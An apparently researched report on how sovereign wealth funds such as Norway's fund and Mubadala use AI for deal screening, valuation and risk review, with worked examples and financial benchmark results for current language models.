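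Two of the Norwegian fund's larger projects resemble tools Mubadala might want. King (2026), in *Harnessing AI to help run Norway's US$2 trillion sovereign wealth fund*, describes the first, which staff nicknamed the "bad apples project". AI agents search news, government filings and local media in many languages for signs of trouble at companies the fund owns, such as a supply problem or a scandal, and human analysts follow up the warnings. Chief Investment Officer's *World's Largest Sovereign Wealth Fund Embeds AI Into Portfolio Management* cites the fund's responsible-investment report to confirm that language models screen the entire portfolio. The second project drafts agendas for managers' meetings with company executives, using earlier notes, investment papers and recent news.

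The table sets out the main claims with the basis for each.

| Use | Saving the fund reports | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools for all staff | Productivity up by more than 20% | Employees' answers in an internal survey |
| Deciding when to trade | Part of a 30% cut in trading costs | The fund's estimate, which includes other causes |
| Compiling reports in 16 languages | From days to 10 minutes | Statement by the chief executive |
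| Preparing for company meetings | A large part of three hours per meeting | An engineer's talk at a conference |
| Screening 7,000 companies for risk | No figure | None |

In *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026), Tangen, the chief executive of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, told the Norwegian parliament that the fund had met its target of a productivity gain above 20%. He said the figure came from a survey in which employees report on their own AI usage. A year earlier the figure was 15%, also from internal polls, according to Semafor's *Norway's sovereign wealth fund turns to AI* (2025).

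People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, because they remember the quick results and forget the time they spent correcting wrong answers. In the Norwegian survey, staff were also estimating their own gains three years after Tangen had set a goal of 20%. Since they knew what he wanted, a result just above the target would be expected whether or not the gain was real. A better method would be to choose at random who gets to use AI and time similar tasks done with and without it.

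Another figure, 213,000 working hours saved, has spread even more widely because Anthropic used it in marketing. It looks like the survey's 20% multiplied by all employees' working hours, so it probably isn't separate evidence. Twenty per cent of 678 employees is equivalent to about 136 people, and 213,000 hours divided among them is about 1,570 hours each, close to a full working year. The meeting assistant could explain only a small part of the total. The fund holds about 3,200 company meetings a year, so at three hours each, preparation takes 9,600 hours. Eliminating all of it would save less than 5% of the 213,000 hours.

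The marketing caused embarrassment in Norway. Nordseth (2026), in *Oljefondsjefen stilte opp for AI-reklame*, reports that Anthropic's website quoted Tangen calling Claude indispensable, and that the fund's head of communications later conceded that the fund should have refused to take part. A law professor warned that Tangen's praise could disqualify the fund when it next buys AI services. It is also awkward for an investor that has publicly endorsed a supplier to announce that the tool disappointed. Mubadala would find this even harder because it has closer ties to its suppliers.

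Staff numbers provide little evidence for or against a 20% gain. The workforce grew from 572 to 678 between 2022 and 2025, which the fund attributes mainly to operations, IT security and risk management, but such a gain is still possible if people did more or better work. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Strategy 25 close out report* also says that internal management costs fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hundredths of a per cent of the fund's assets. This is weak evidence of efficiency because the assets grew much faster than the costs. Applied to the fund's value at the end of each year, those rates give costs of roughly 3.7 billion kroner in 2022 and 4.9 billion in 2025, a rise of about a third, while the fund's value rose by 71%.

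The strongest claim concerns trading costs, because any money a fund saves on trading adds directly to its return. The close-out report estimates a reduction of 5.8 billion kroner for 2023 to 2025, while Tangen told parliament 4.8 billion for the same period, and both describe the reduction as about 30%. Since only one digit differs, a likely explanation is an error in one of the texts. The bigger problem is that nobody has published how much of the saving came from AI. The report also credits reorganised trading teams, more large block trades, better relations with brokers and improved market conditions, and Tangen calls AI "a significant component".

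Norway's fund does not yet let AI make investment decisions because the tools still make errors, its officials told Reuters in March 2026. They expect to eventually let AI agents make some limited decisions while people monitor them. Mubadala has about the same arrangement but has not given a reason for it.

Much of the Norwegian fund's experience may not apply to Mubadala. The Norwegian fund trades constantly, and almost everything it owns is listed shares and bonds, which have public accounts and daily prices. Only about a fifth of Mubadala's portfolio is in such assets. Tangen also stressed that his fund moved to a cloud-based system in 2018 and then spent years cleaning and organising its data. Mubadala plans to bring its deal documents together in 2027, which suggests that it is still partway through the same work, with messier material.

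### The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, and a survey of private equity firms

Mubadala's larger neighbour, ADIA, has said less about its use of AI. At a board meeting in late November 2026, its directors reviewed how its departments develop and use AI. The chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, wrote afterwards that they had discussed expanding its use, including in analysis tools and investment management, to support efficiency and the quality of decisions. In the statement, carried by Al Bayan, he named no product or supplier and reported no savings. These aims are so close to those of the Mubadala agreement that they seem to be standard language for such projects in Abu Dhabi.

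The survey most relevant to whether Mubadala is typical is one it helped run for the white paper with MGX and Bain. It covered 30 private equity firms that together managed $3.2 trillion. These were not sovereign investors, but private equity is Mubadala's largest type of asset. The World Economic Forum's *How AI can redefine investment strategy and generate value for financial firms* (2025), an article written from Mubadala's point of view, reports the results. Only 2% expected significant value from AI in 2025, while 93% expected moderate to substantial benefits within three to five years. Eighteen percent of funds already saw AI delivering value in the operations of companies they owned.

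These percentages are odd for a sample of 30 firms, because 2% would be less than one firm and 18% would be about five and a half. Perhaps the researchers weighted the answers by firm size, or counted several people at some firms. The article doesn't explain, and it attributes the 2% to firms in one place and to "general partners" (private equity fund managers) in another.

The rise from 2% to 93% is also partly due to wording. The first figure counts only those who expected "significant" value, but the second includes those who expected "moderate" benefits. Some of the other 98% may already have expected moderate benefits in 2025. The three organisations behind the survey also had commercial interests in AI. MGX invests in it, Mubadala part-owns MGX, and Bain was selling (In)Alpha by the end of the year.

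The 2% figure is still informative. The sponsors had good reason to find enthusiasm, yet they reported that at the start of 2025 hardly any of these firms expected much from AI that year. According to the article, most use of AI up to then was to help people work faster. Models have improved greatly since, so the figure is weak evidence of what firms expect in late 2026. The forecast for three to five years ahead cannot be checked until 2028 at the earliest.

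### What saved hours are worth to an investor

Nearly everything in these accounts comes from organisations that bought, built or sell the systems. It may still be accurate, since executives who speak to a parliament have reason to be careful, and Tangen disclosed the survey behind his main number. But a fund whose AI project had failed would be unlikely to discuss it at a conference, so the public examples lean towards success.

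The larger gap is between time saved and returns. If the 213,000 hours in Norway are entirely real, fall within one year, and are worth an illustrative $100 each, the saving is about $21 million. That is 0.001 per cent of a $2.1 trillion fund, too small to notice in any year's results. The trading saving is more than twenty times as large, even on the lower of the two figures, but is still only 0.02 or 0.03 per cent of the fund's value.

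The packaging company example shows the same thing for a single deal. If AI saves the team 500 hours in the data room, the fund saves $50,000 at the same hourly cost. If AI finds the clause about the large customer, the estimated value of the company falls by $171 million, and the fund avoids overpaying by about $51 million for its 30% stake, which is about a thousand times the savings from the shorter review. But if the team saves those 500 hours by trusting a summary and misses the clause as a result, an internal survey would still count the time saved as a productivity gain.

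The question for Mubadala is whether AI changes which deals it makes and at what price, and the Norwegian fund's results so far are not encouraging. From 2023 to 2025, while the fund was bringing AI into its research, its return was 0.31 percentage points below its benchmark, the market index it tries to beat. Property investments were the main cause, and their results can hardly be attributed to AI. The shares picked by the fund's own staff are more relevant, because the staff use AI to research companies and test their reasoning. Their picks reduced the fund's relative return by 0.02 percentage points a year, while the outside managers it hired added 0.06.

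This is not evidence that AI made the choices worse, because the amounts are tiny, the tools were new for much of the period, and nobody knows how the same staff would have done without them. It does mean that employees can perceive a 20% gain in productivity without visibly picking better investments.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund has a tool that could be used to test whether AI improves investment decisions. Its Investment Simulator analyses portfolio managers' past decisions and gives them feedback on their mistakes, and by the end of 2025 it supported 159 equity portfolios. Mubadala could test its copilot in a similar way by filing the AI's written opinion before each committee vote and then tracking the outcome of every proposal, including those the committee rejected. Even if it began with the copilot's first meeting in January 2025, the first useful results would arrive around 2029,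 because most of its investments take years to succeed or fail.

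## How an AI system could do the three tasks

The parties have not published the system's design, and the official text in Gulf News lists the three tasks without giving a method. But engineers have documented several current systems that do similar work, and OpenAI has described its own products for investors. The valuations, company counts and scenarios in the examples are illustrative.

### What OpenAI sells to investors

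OpenAI launched a ready-made product for financial firms less than two months before the signing. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that runs on the GPT-6 Astra model and comes with data from suppliers such as PitchBook and Crunchbase, which track private companies. Users can trace a figure in an answer to its source table or passage. The product can also connect to Datasite, a company that hosts data rooms. OpenAI developed it with two investment banks, Morgan Stanley and Evercore, and started with investment banking and research on listed shares. Private equity, Mubadala's largest type of asset, is close to investment banking, since bankers also value companies that are for sale.

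Three of OpenAI's more general products could also be useful to an investor. One works inside Excel. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes another, ChatGPT Work, as an agent that can work on a project for hours, with the user approving important actions. The third is Frontier, the platform that ADNOC will use. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a way for a company to connect agents to its databases and give each agent its own identity and permissions. OpenAI's engineers work with the customer's staff to set it up.

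Mubadala seems more likely to get a custom system than a subscription to the finance product, because a subscription would probably not need a third party such as Inception42. Local computing may be another reason. The standard ChatGPT service with UAE inference offered the GPT-5.6 models, while the finance product runs on GPT-6 Astra, so a fund that wanted the finance product with UAE inference might have to negotiate special terms.

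### Investment analysis

Suppose a cold-storage company is for sale and its data room holds 5,000 files. That is usually too much text to give a model at once, so the agent first has to find the relevant passages, a step called retrieval. Typically, software converts the files to text, cuts the text into short passages, and turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The software also turns the agent's question into an embedding and returns the passages that match it most closely, often about five. The model then answers from those passages.

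Splitting a document into passages can separate the figures in financial tables from their units and years. Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026) studied the 780-page accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat in *Beyond Top-K*. The accounts give some amounts in lakh (100,000 rupees) and others in crore (10 million), and the heading that states the unit is typically 13 lines above the figure. If a split falls between them, the model could misread the amount by a factor of 100, with no sign that the unit is missing. Software that copied the headings into each passage almost eliminated this problem, but more than a quarter of the passages with figures still had no year attached.

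There are at least two ways to avoid this problem. *FinSAgent* (2026), a system for American company filings, keeps each table whole and searches a short summary of it. Tamang and colleagues instead gave the agent a word search, an outline of the document and the ability to read any range of lines, so that it could look further up the page for a heading. This worked better than search by embeddings but not clearly better than an ordinary keyword search, so a fund may not need anything elaborate.

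A search can also find the right document but miss the right page. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) measures this failure separately. One remedy is for the agent to list the figures it needs, check which are still missing and search again, as the system in *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026) does.

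Better searching can't fix errors made when software converts a file. In the Gujarat accounts, the conversion from PDF moved some decimal points into the table cell below, so an interest rate of 11.00% became 1100. A rule that flags any interest rate above, say, 50% would catch that error, but somebody would have to check the original page to catch a rate of 11% that became 1.1%.

Next the agent extracts the facts. *From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) describes LEXI, a system that German researchers are still building with a law firm. For each question about a document, the model returns an answer, an explanation and a supporting quote with its page number. It also labels the answer as copied, inferred or not found. Ordinary code then searches the document for the quote and, if it finds it, LEXI highlights it on the page. If the quote isn't there, the answer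 appears without a highlight, so the lawyer knows to distrust it.

The "not found" label matters because a model that must always return a number will sometimes invent one. *A Multi-Agent Orchestration Framework for Venture Capital Due Diligence* (Alexandrou and Pramatari, 2026) describes a system for a Greek venture capital fund that uses the same label. The system looks for accounts in the national business registry, then in commercial databases, and prints "Not Found" in the report if both searches fail.

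After gathering the facts, the agent values the company. Language models make arithmetic mistakes, so a well-designed system has the model write a formula and leaves the calculation to code or a spreadsheet. The formula from the packaging example is *V* = *C* / (*r* − *g*), where *V* is the company's value, *C* is next year's cash flow, *r* is the required return (also called the discount rate) and *g* is the growth rate. If the cold-storage company will produce $100 million in cash next year, with *r* at 9% and *g* at 3%, it is worth $100 million / 0.06, or about $1,667 million.

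Suppose the seller's plan has two growth tables, one showing cash flow growing by 3% a year and the other showing the volume of stored goods growing by 4%. If the agent uses the 4% rate for cash flow, it will value the company at $2,000 million, which is 20% too high. A fund buying 30% of the company at that valuation would overpay by $100 million.

This valuation would pass most automatic checks. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents for a full valuation workbook, a short memo and a file linking each key assumption to a source, then ran eight checks for serious faults. For example, the balance sheet must balance, forecasts must be live formulas, and every source link must lead somewhere. The workbook with the wrong growth rate could meet all three conditions, because its arithmetic is right and its link leads to a real table that contains the 4%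 figure.

The result wouldn't look odd to an experienced reader either. When Lu and colleagues compared different professionals' valuations of the same company, the discount rates typically differed by about 1.5 percentage points and the resulting share prices by 25%. An error of one point in the growth rate is hard to notice among differences that large. To catch it, a person or a second program has to open the source and read the table's heading.

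The second program must work from the original document, not the first agent's notes. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant in which code rejects any draft containing a number that is absent from the calculated notes. When asked about Nvidia's revenue, the assistant gave sample figures for AMD, a rival chip maker, under Nvidia's name. The draft passed because its numbers matched the notes, which were about the wrong company. In a separate experiment, the researchers planted wrong figures in the evidence. Checking against the original passage caught about twice as many errors as checking against the shared evidence.

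Finally, the agent drafts the paper for the investment committee. LEXI builds its reports only from findings that lawyers have already reviewed, and the model is not allowed to change the risk ratings the lawyers assigned. The draft may still leave out an important finding, and checking source links won't reveal the omission because they cover only what the draft includes. A fund could have code compare the draft with the list of findings that lawyers rated high-risk, and send the draft back if any are missing.

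### Opportunity identification

A search for investments starts from a list of companies, often taken from a commercial database. According to OpenAI, PitchBook's connection to ChatGPT returns company profiles, financing histories and valuations as separate fields with their sources. Code can use these fields to apply the fund's fixed limits on size, country and industry, and the model is needed only for material that doesn't fit in a field, such as brochures and news. The database can introduce errors before any AI runs, because a family firm that has never raised outside money may have a thin entry or none at all. The fund will then hear of the firm only if someone contacts it.

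The model also has to judge text written to impress investors. *DealsFlow* (Tang and Carson, 2026) describes a system in use at Sapphire Capital Partners, a British fund that invests in young companies. A language model reads a company's pitch and rates it from 0 to 100 in six categories, such as founders and market, and code combines the ratings. In the four factual categories, code caps the rating unless an outside source backs it up. The cap is 78 for an early-stage company and 60 for a more mature one, which should have left more public evidence. The model then checks the ratings for contradictions and may lower each by up to 20 points but never raise it.

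Both safeguards help keep the model from overrating weak companies that look strong, but neither can correct the rating of a strong company that the model underrated. The cap may even keep that rating low if little has been written about the company.

Suppose a fund has a list of 2,000 companies, 40 of which are worth pursuing. A screen that catches 80% of the good companies and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag 32 good companies and 196 bad ones. Only 14% of the 228 flagged companies would be good, even though the screen classified about 90% of the full list correctly, because the list has so many more bad companies than good ones.

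The table compares this screen with no screen and with a looser one that catches 95% of the good companies but also flags 25% of the rest. The review time is set at 45 minutes per company reviewed, about what a first review by hand took in Tang and Carson's study.

| | Names to review | Good ones found | Good ones missed | Staff hours | Hours per good company found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 2,000 | 40 | 0 | 1,500 | 37.5 |
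| Screen in the example | 228 | 32 | 8 | 171 | 5.3 |
| Looser screen | 528 | 38 | 2 | 396 | 10.4 |

The first screen saves 1,329 hours. Staff still spend 147 of the remaining 171 hours on companies that prove unsuitable, but this takes much less time than reviewing every company. AI could shorten the reviews as well. In Tang and Carson's small comparison of 20 applications, analysts who started from DealsFlow's report needed 19 minutes per application instead of 45, and they spent half of those 19 minutes checking and correcting the report. The study did not compare the quality of the analysts' conclusions.

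The eight missed companies are the harder problem. With the looser screen, the fund finds six of them for 225 more hours of work, or 37.5 hours each. At $100 an hour, that costs $3,750 per company, which is little for a fund that might invest $100 million or more in one of them. A large investor should therefore probably prefer a looser screen than the one that looks most efficient, provided that staff review the whole list with equal care.

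It is also hard to find out how many good companies a screen misses. The first screen rejects 1,772 names, including eight good companies. If staff spend 75 hours reviewing 100 of these names at random, there is a 63% chance that they find none of the eight and wrongly conclude that the screen misses nothing.

Testing the screen on old deals is easier but introduces hindsight bias. Successful companies generate more news and filings, so a system that searches today's web may favor companies because they have already succeeded. The model may also have learned from its training data how some companies turned out. Tang and Carson could not rule out either effect. They also could not measure missed companies, because their historical data included only companies the fund had bought. Mubadala's archive could help with this if it includes rejected proposals.

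DealsFlow may reject an application automatically if its score is too low, but only a person can approve one. No later stage would catch a wrongful rejection, so this rule is less cautious than it looks. The fund could require a person to look briefly at borderline rejections, which are the most likely to include good companies.

### Risk assessment

The simplest way to measure a risk is a sensitivity test, which means changing one assumption and seeing how far the value moves. If the required return on the cold-storage company is 10% instead of 9%, its value falls from $1,667 million to $1,429 million. Code can calculate a whole grid of these values at once. The values are in millions of dollars.

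| | Growth 2% | Growth 3% | Growth 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate 8% | 1,667 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Discount rate 9% | 1,429 | 1,667 | 2,000 |
| Discount rate 10% | 1,250 | 1,429 | 1,667 |

The highest value is twice the lowest, even though neither rate differs from the starting case by more than one point. A committee that sees only the middle value will think the estimate is more precise than it is.

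A sensitivity test can fail without anyone noticing. If a forecast cell contains a pasted number instead of a formula, it stays the same when the growth rate changes, and the company looks safer than it is. This is one of the eight faults that Lu and colleagues check for, and an analyst can also catch it by changing an input and checking whether the total changes. OpenAI's spreadsheet tool is designed to keep forecasts linked to their inputs. *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the tool builds models from live formulas, links its explanations to particular cells and asks permission before it edits anything. It also says that complex formulas may need correction by hand.

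Choosing what to vary is harder. Textbooks cover discount and growth rates, but a cold-storage company may depend far more on the price of electricity. The agents that Lu and colleagues tested seldom ran sensitivity tests on factors specific to the business, so an analyst who knows the industry would have to ask for them.

Scenario analysis changes several assumptions at once, because they tend to move together in a crisis. Suppose electricity prices jump, next year's cash flow falls to $85 million, growth slows to 2%, and investors want a 10% return because the business now looks riskier. The company is then worth $85 million / (0.10 − 0.02), or $1,063 million, 36% less than in the starting case.

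An agent can run dozens of these scenarios in the time an analyst needs for one, but a scenario may be internally inconsistent. For example, if the company's contracts let it pass higher electricity costs on to customers, its cash flow might hardly fall. The agent should search the contracts for such a term before it changes the cash flow, and somebody who knows the business should read the assumptions. The committee must still judge whether the list of scenarios is complete and how likely each one is, because there is no comparable check for either.

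Other risks are in the wording of contracts. Lawyers phrase change-of-control clauses, like the one in the packaging company's customer contract, in many ways, so a search for one phrase will miss some. Searching by meaning works better here than it does for tables. *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* (2025), a test of legal search, includes plain descriptions of 45 kinds of clause, which a system can match against contracts. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) tests whether a model can find every such provision across a set of bond prospectuses and quote the text. An invented or misattributed quotation scores zero, even if it seems relevant.

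Checking quotations can expose clauses that the system invented, but not clauses that it missed. LEXI, for example, could miss a clause because it first sorts each document into one of 72 types, and the type determines which questions the model gets about it. If LEXI files a customer contract under the wrong type, the model may never get the question about changes of ownership. Lawyers can correct the type, but LEXI can also apply a label directly when the model returns only one, so a wrong label might go unnoticed. LEXI does mark files that it can't open or read, so lawyers can tell an unread document from one that lacks the clause. To test for missed clauses, a fund could add a few invented contracts with known clauses to its copy of the data room and count how many of those clauses the system finds.

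The same extraction can reveal risks that no single company's file would show. Suppose a fund owns five companies worth $400 million each, and each makes 20% of its sales to the same carmaker. If the carmaker fails and values fall in proportion, each company loses $80 million in value, which its managers might consider bearable, but the fund loses $400 million at once. To find such risks in advance, an agent would extract the main customers and suppliers from each company's records, and code would look for names that recur across companies. OpenAI's data agent, which connects to a company's databases and investigates changes, might suit this work, though OpenAI presents it as a tool for questions about sales and spending. ChatGPT Work could repeat the search every month.

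Portfolio spreadsheets have no standard format, according to *FinSheet-Bench* (2026), and one company may list a customer by its brand name while another lists the same customer under the name of a local subsidiary. Code that requires identical names will miss the connection, but accepting similar names may combine two unrelated businesses. Company registration numbers solve much of the naming problem where the records include them, and a person can review the doubtful matches.

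Confidentiality may limit such a search more than the technology does. Investors often keep teams apart so that confidential information about one company can't influence trading in another, and OpenAI's finance product lets a firm set up separate workspaces for this purpose. An agent confined to one workspace can't compare companies across workspaces. The fund could let each workspace send the central risk staff only a customer's registration number and share of sales, if its agreements with the companies and its co-investors allow even that.

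## What tests of AI on financial analysis show

The best current models answer most routine questions about a listed company's accounts correctly, but are less reliable at building the long spreadsheets that investors use to value a purchase. Testing firms update the models' scores every few weeks. There is less evidence on whether AI helps investors predict results or choose better deals, and much of it comes from older models.

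### Questions about company filings

Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work, has a benchmark in which agents use American company filings to answer analysts' questions. The company's *Finance Agent* (2026) describes version 2, which has 927 questions written for the level of a second- or third-year analyst at an investment bank. One question is how efficiently the retailers Home Depot and Lowe's manage their inventory, and what the difference is in days. The agent can search filings and the web, look up share prices and use a calculator, and it has two hours to answer.

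Three language models grade each answer against a list of checks. An answer that fails any "dealbreaker" check scores zero. This suits financial work because a well-argued answer with the wrong profit figure is useless to an investor.

Version 2.1 has since replaced version 2. The table gives scores from Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) as of 25 November 2026 and from a second Vals test, in which agents build financial models in Excel.

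| Model | Developer | Questions on filings | Excel models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 69.5% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 68.6% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 67.8% | 75.8% |
| Qwen 4 Max | Alibaba | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 61.5% | 70.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 60.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 58.9% | 74.3% |

OpenAI's strongest model is close to the best at building spreadsheets but almost nine points behind the best at answering questions. Of the 15 models for which Vals AI reports scores by test, only two score lower on the questions, and both are from OpenAI. OpenAI's models may do worse on the questions because they stop searching sooner. Across the whole index, GPT-6.2 Astra used about a quarter as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) as Claude Fable 5.2, and Vals AI noticed on version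 2 that the top performers made relatively many tool calls. If that is the reason, engineers could narrow the gap by making the agent search again before it answers.

Scores from different versions of the test can't be compared. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's o3 led an early version with 48.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 led Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026) with 64.4%. Vals AI then made the questions harder, and Opus 4.7 scored 51.5% on version 2. The same models scored higher on version 2.1 than on version 2, by two points for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and nine for Claude Opus 5.5.

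The averages also hide large differences between kinds of question. These were the best scores by any model in each category of version 2:

| Kind of question | Best score |
|---|---|
| Analysing a company's reported earnings | 84.8% |
| Summarising and comparing filings | 83.4% |
| Extracting and calculating reported figures | 81.8% |
| Share-price reactions and trading performance | 79.7% |
| Analysing disclosures | 74.5% |
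| Adjusting reported figures | 60.5% |
| Valuing a company against similar listed ones | 52.0% |
| Comparing prices paid in past takeovers | 49.8% |
| Financial modelling | 34.5% |

The bottom three are the ones a fund uses to decide what to pay for a company. They involve taking figures from several documents and putting them on the same basis, for example by treating leases the same way at every company, so there are more chances to make a mistake.

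Partial credit makes the models look somewhat better. If an answer counts only when it passes every check, the best score falls to roughly half (Vals AI gives 50.9% in one place and 55.8% in another, probably because it updated only one of them). Vals AI gives no scores for human analysts, so readers can't tell whether half is poor or about what a junior analyst would get.

### Long documents and contracts

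Filings are searchable and fairly uniform. GDP.pdf, a test created by the data company Surge AI, is closer to the reading done in a data room. It uses 100 professional documents, which total 4,592 pages of text, tables, charts and footnotes. In September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, meeting every criterion on 33.2% of tasks.

That result sounds worse than it is, because the test has 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per document. If there is one task per document and errors are independent, a model that meets each criterion 92% of the time will meet all 13 on only about a third of the tasks. Investors need to know which 8% the model gets wrong, since a missed exclusion in a footnote may matter more than everything else on the page.

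The other test, Vals AI's *CorpFin* (2026), used long credit agreements, the contracts that set a company's borrowing terms. The best model answered 73.2% of the questions correctly in August 2026. Vals AI then retired the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separated the leading models. It is odd for a test to saturate with about a quarter of the answers still wrong. Some of the remaining questions may be ambiguous, or the leading models may share a weakness, which would be worse for a fund that hoped to use one model to check another.

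### Building a financial model

Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that would each take an expert at least five hours. The agent gets a business scenario and source files and must produce a working spreadsheet. In half of the test, it fills in a prepared template, and software compares each cell with an expert's version. In the other half, it starts from an empty workbook, and graders score the finished spreadsheet on numbers, formulas and presentation.

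On version 1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 89% of the formula checks and 87% of the presentation checks, the best presentation score of all 77 models, but only 60% of the checks on the numbers themselves. A formula passes if it points to the right cells, but its result is still wrong if one of those cells holds a wrong value. A reviewer who judges a spreadsheet by its tidiness and live formulas would therefore trust it too much.

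Buyout models and discounted cash flow models, the kind used to value the packaging company, were the hardest, and no AI model scored above 70% on either. Each is one long chain of calculations, so errors accumulate. If a spreadsheet has 30 linked steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, the final figure will be right only 74% of the time.

Agents did best on "dataroom summaries", with top scores in the high 80s. The sample task is narrower than the category's name suggests. The agent gets one clean file of a software company's customer data and must analyze which customers stayed. It doesn't have to find the file among 5,000 others or notice that the seller left something out.

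### Comparisons with human experts

One study, *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), did give the same work to people. It set 25 tasks across five types of financial model, and experts built and graded models for ten of them by hand. Its authors work mainly at the financial data company S&P Global and its AI subsidiary Kensho.

| | Human experts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
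| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Average time | 18.3 hours | 0.97 hours | 0.71 hours |
| Models quicker to rebuild than to repair | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The experts scored just over 75%, so a score in the seventies is not necessarily bad. GPT-5.4 scored higher than the human on three of the ten tasks.

The time a fund saves depends heavily on the last row. The experts took more than 2.5 hours to grade each spreadsheet. If a fund spent 2.5 hours reviewing each one and had a person redo those that couldn't be repaired, the average human time with GPT-5.4 would be 2.5 hours plus a fifth of 18.3 hours, or about six hours. With Opus 4.6 it would be 13.5 hours, which would eliminate most of the saving. Neither figure includes time spent fixing the spreadsheets worth keeping.

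Human experts may well have lost their lead by now. Krumdick and colleagues tested models from early 2026, and the experts scored about six points higher than GPT-5.4. On version 1 of the Vals spreadsheet test, GPT-6 Astra scored seven points higher than GPT-5.5, which is newer than GPT-5.4. The two tests use different scales, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026) cites a test of complete research reports in which professional analysts scored 2.84 on a four-point scale and AI scored 2.31. AllMind, a vendor in this market, compiled those results in August, before OpenAI released its current models.

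Krumdick and colleagues also had a language model grade the same work and compared its marks with the experts'. The model consistently gave AI-built spreadsheets higher marks than the experts did, even with a detailed marking scheme, and it seemed to favour its own work. The correlation between its marks and the experts' was 0.62 with the scheme and only 0.20 without it. Vals AI also uses language models for grading. Its narrow checks should reduce the problem, but its absolute scores could still be a little generous.

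### Guessing

Artificial Analysis publishes a separate test of whether a model admits that it doesn't know something. It covers factual questions in business, law, health and other fields, and the model has to answer from memory. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines a "hallucination rate" as

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

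*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. This rate excludes the questions the model got right, so it does not mean that 59% of the model's answers were wrong.

If GPT-6.2 Astra, which is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions answered correctly, got 70 out of 100 right, it would answer about 18 of the other 30 wrongly and mostly decline the rest. About one in five of its definite answers would then be wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gives wrong answers to 11% of the questions it doesn't get right, and Gemini 4 Argon to 4%. Carbon's net score (right answers minus wrong ones) is 54, which works out at about 59 right and five wrong out of 100. It gets fewer questions right than Astra, but only about one in 14 of its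 definite answers is wrong.

Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch page for the earlier GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and showed 2% a few hours later. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers reflected its best estimate of the model's performance. The 2% doesn't contradict the 59%, because the two figures concern different versions of the model and, it seems, different tests. To interpret a quoted rate, a buyer needs to know what it is a percentage of.

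Models guess partly because most tests reward it. As Artificial Analysis (2025) explained when it launched the benchmark, a test that gives a point for a right answer and takes nothing off for a wrong one gives models, and the labs that train them, a reason to attempt every question. Suppose a wrong answer costs *k* points instead. A model that is right with probability *p* should then answer only if

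$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of one point, it should answer only if it is at least 50% sure, and with a penalty of 19 points, only if it is at least 95% sure.

Due diligence is near the strict end of that range. If an agent reports that a contract's notice period is missing, someone emails the seller, but if it makes up a plausible figure, such as 90 days, nobody asks, and the fund may not learn the true figure until the customer leaves. Suppose a checklist has 200 questions and the data room lacks the answers to 30 of them. An agent that guessed on 59% of those 30 would add about 18 invented answers, while one that guessed on 4% would add about one.

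The rate of invented answers should be lower in practice than on the memory test, because an agent with documents can look for the answer and cite a page. Software that requires a matching quotation, as the German system LEXI does, would expose many of the invented answers that remain. But a tendency to guess does the most harm when the answer is in an annex that the seller never uploaded, because no search can find it. A fund could easily measure this tendency by asking its system questions whose answers are known to be missing from the files.

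### Forecasting profits and prices

A fund also wants to predict a company's future earnings, which no filing contains. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024), in *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo standardised accounts without company names or dates and asked whether each company's earnings would rise or fall the next year. When the researchers told the model to note trends and calculate ratios before predicting, as an analyst would, it was right about 60% of the time. Human analysts were right about 53% of the time in the month after the accounts came out. With a simple instruction, the model did no better than the analysts.

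A much smaller neural network, trained only for this task, did about as well as GPT-4. So the study is better evidence that analysts fail to use some information in accounts than that language models are especially good at forecasting. Predicting the direction correctly also doesn't guarantee a profitable investment, because the price may already reflect the expected change.

Such studies have to deal with look-ahead bias, which arises when a model's training data covers the period it is tested on. For example, a model trained on text from 2023 and asked to assess an airline as if it were 2019 may predict losses because its training data describes the pandemic, which analysts at the time could not have known about. Its forecasts then look more accurate in the test than they would be for events after its training data ends.

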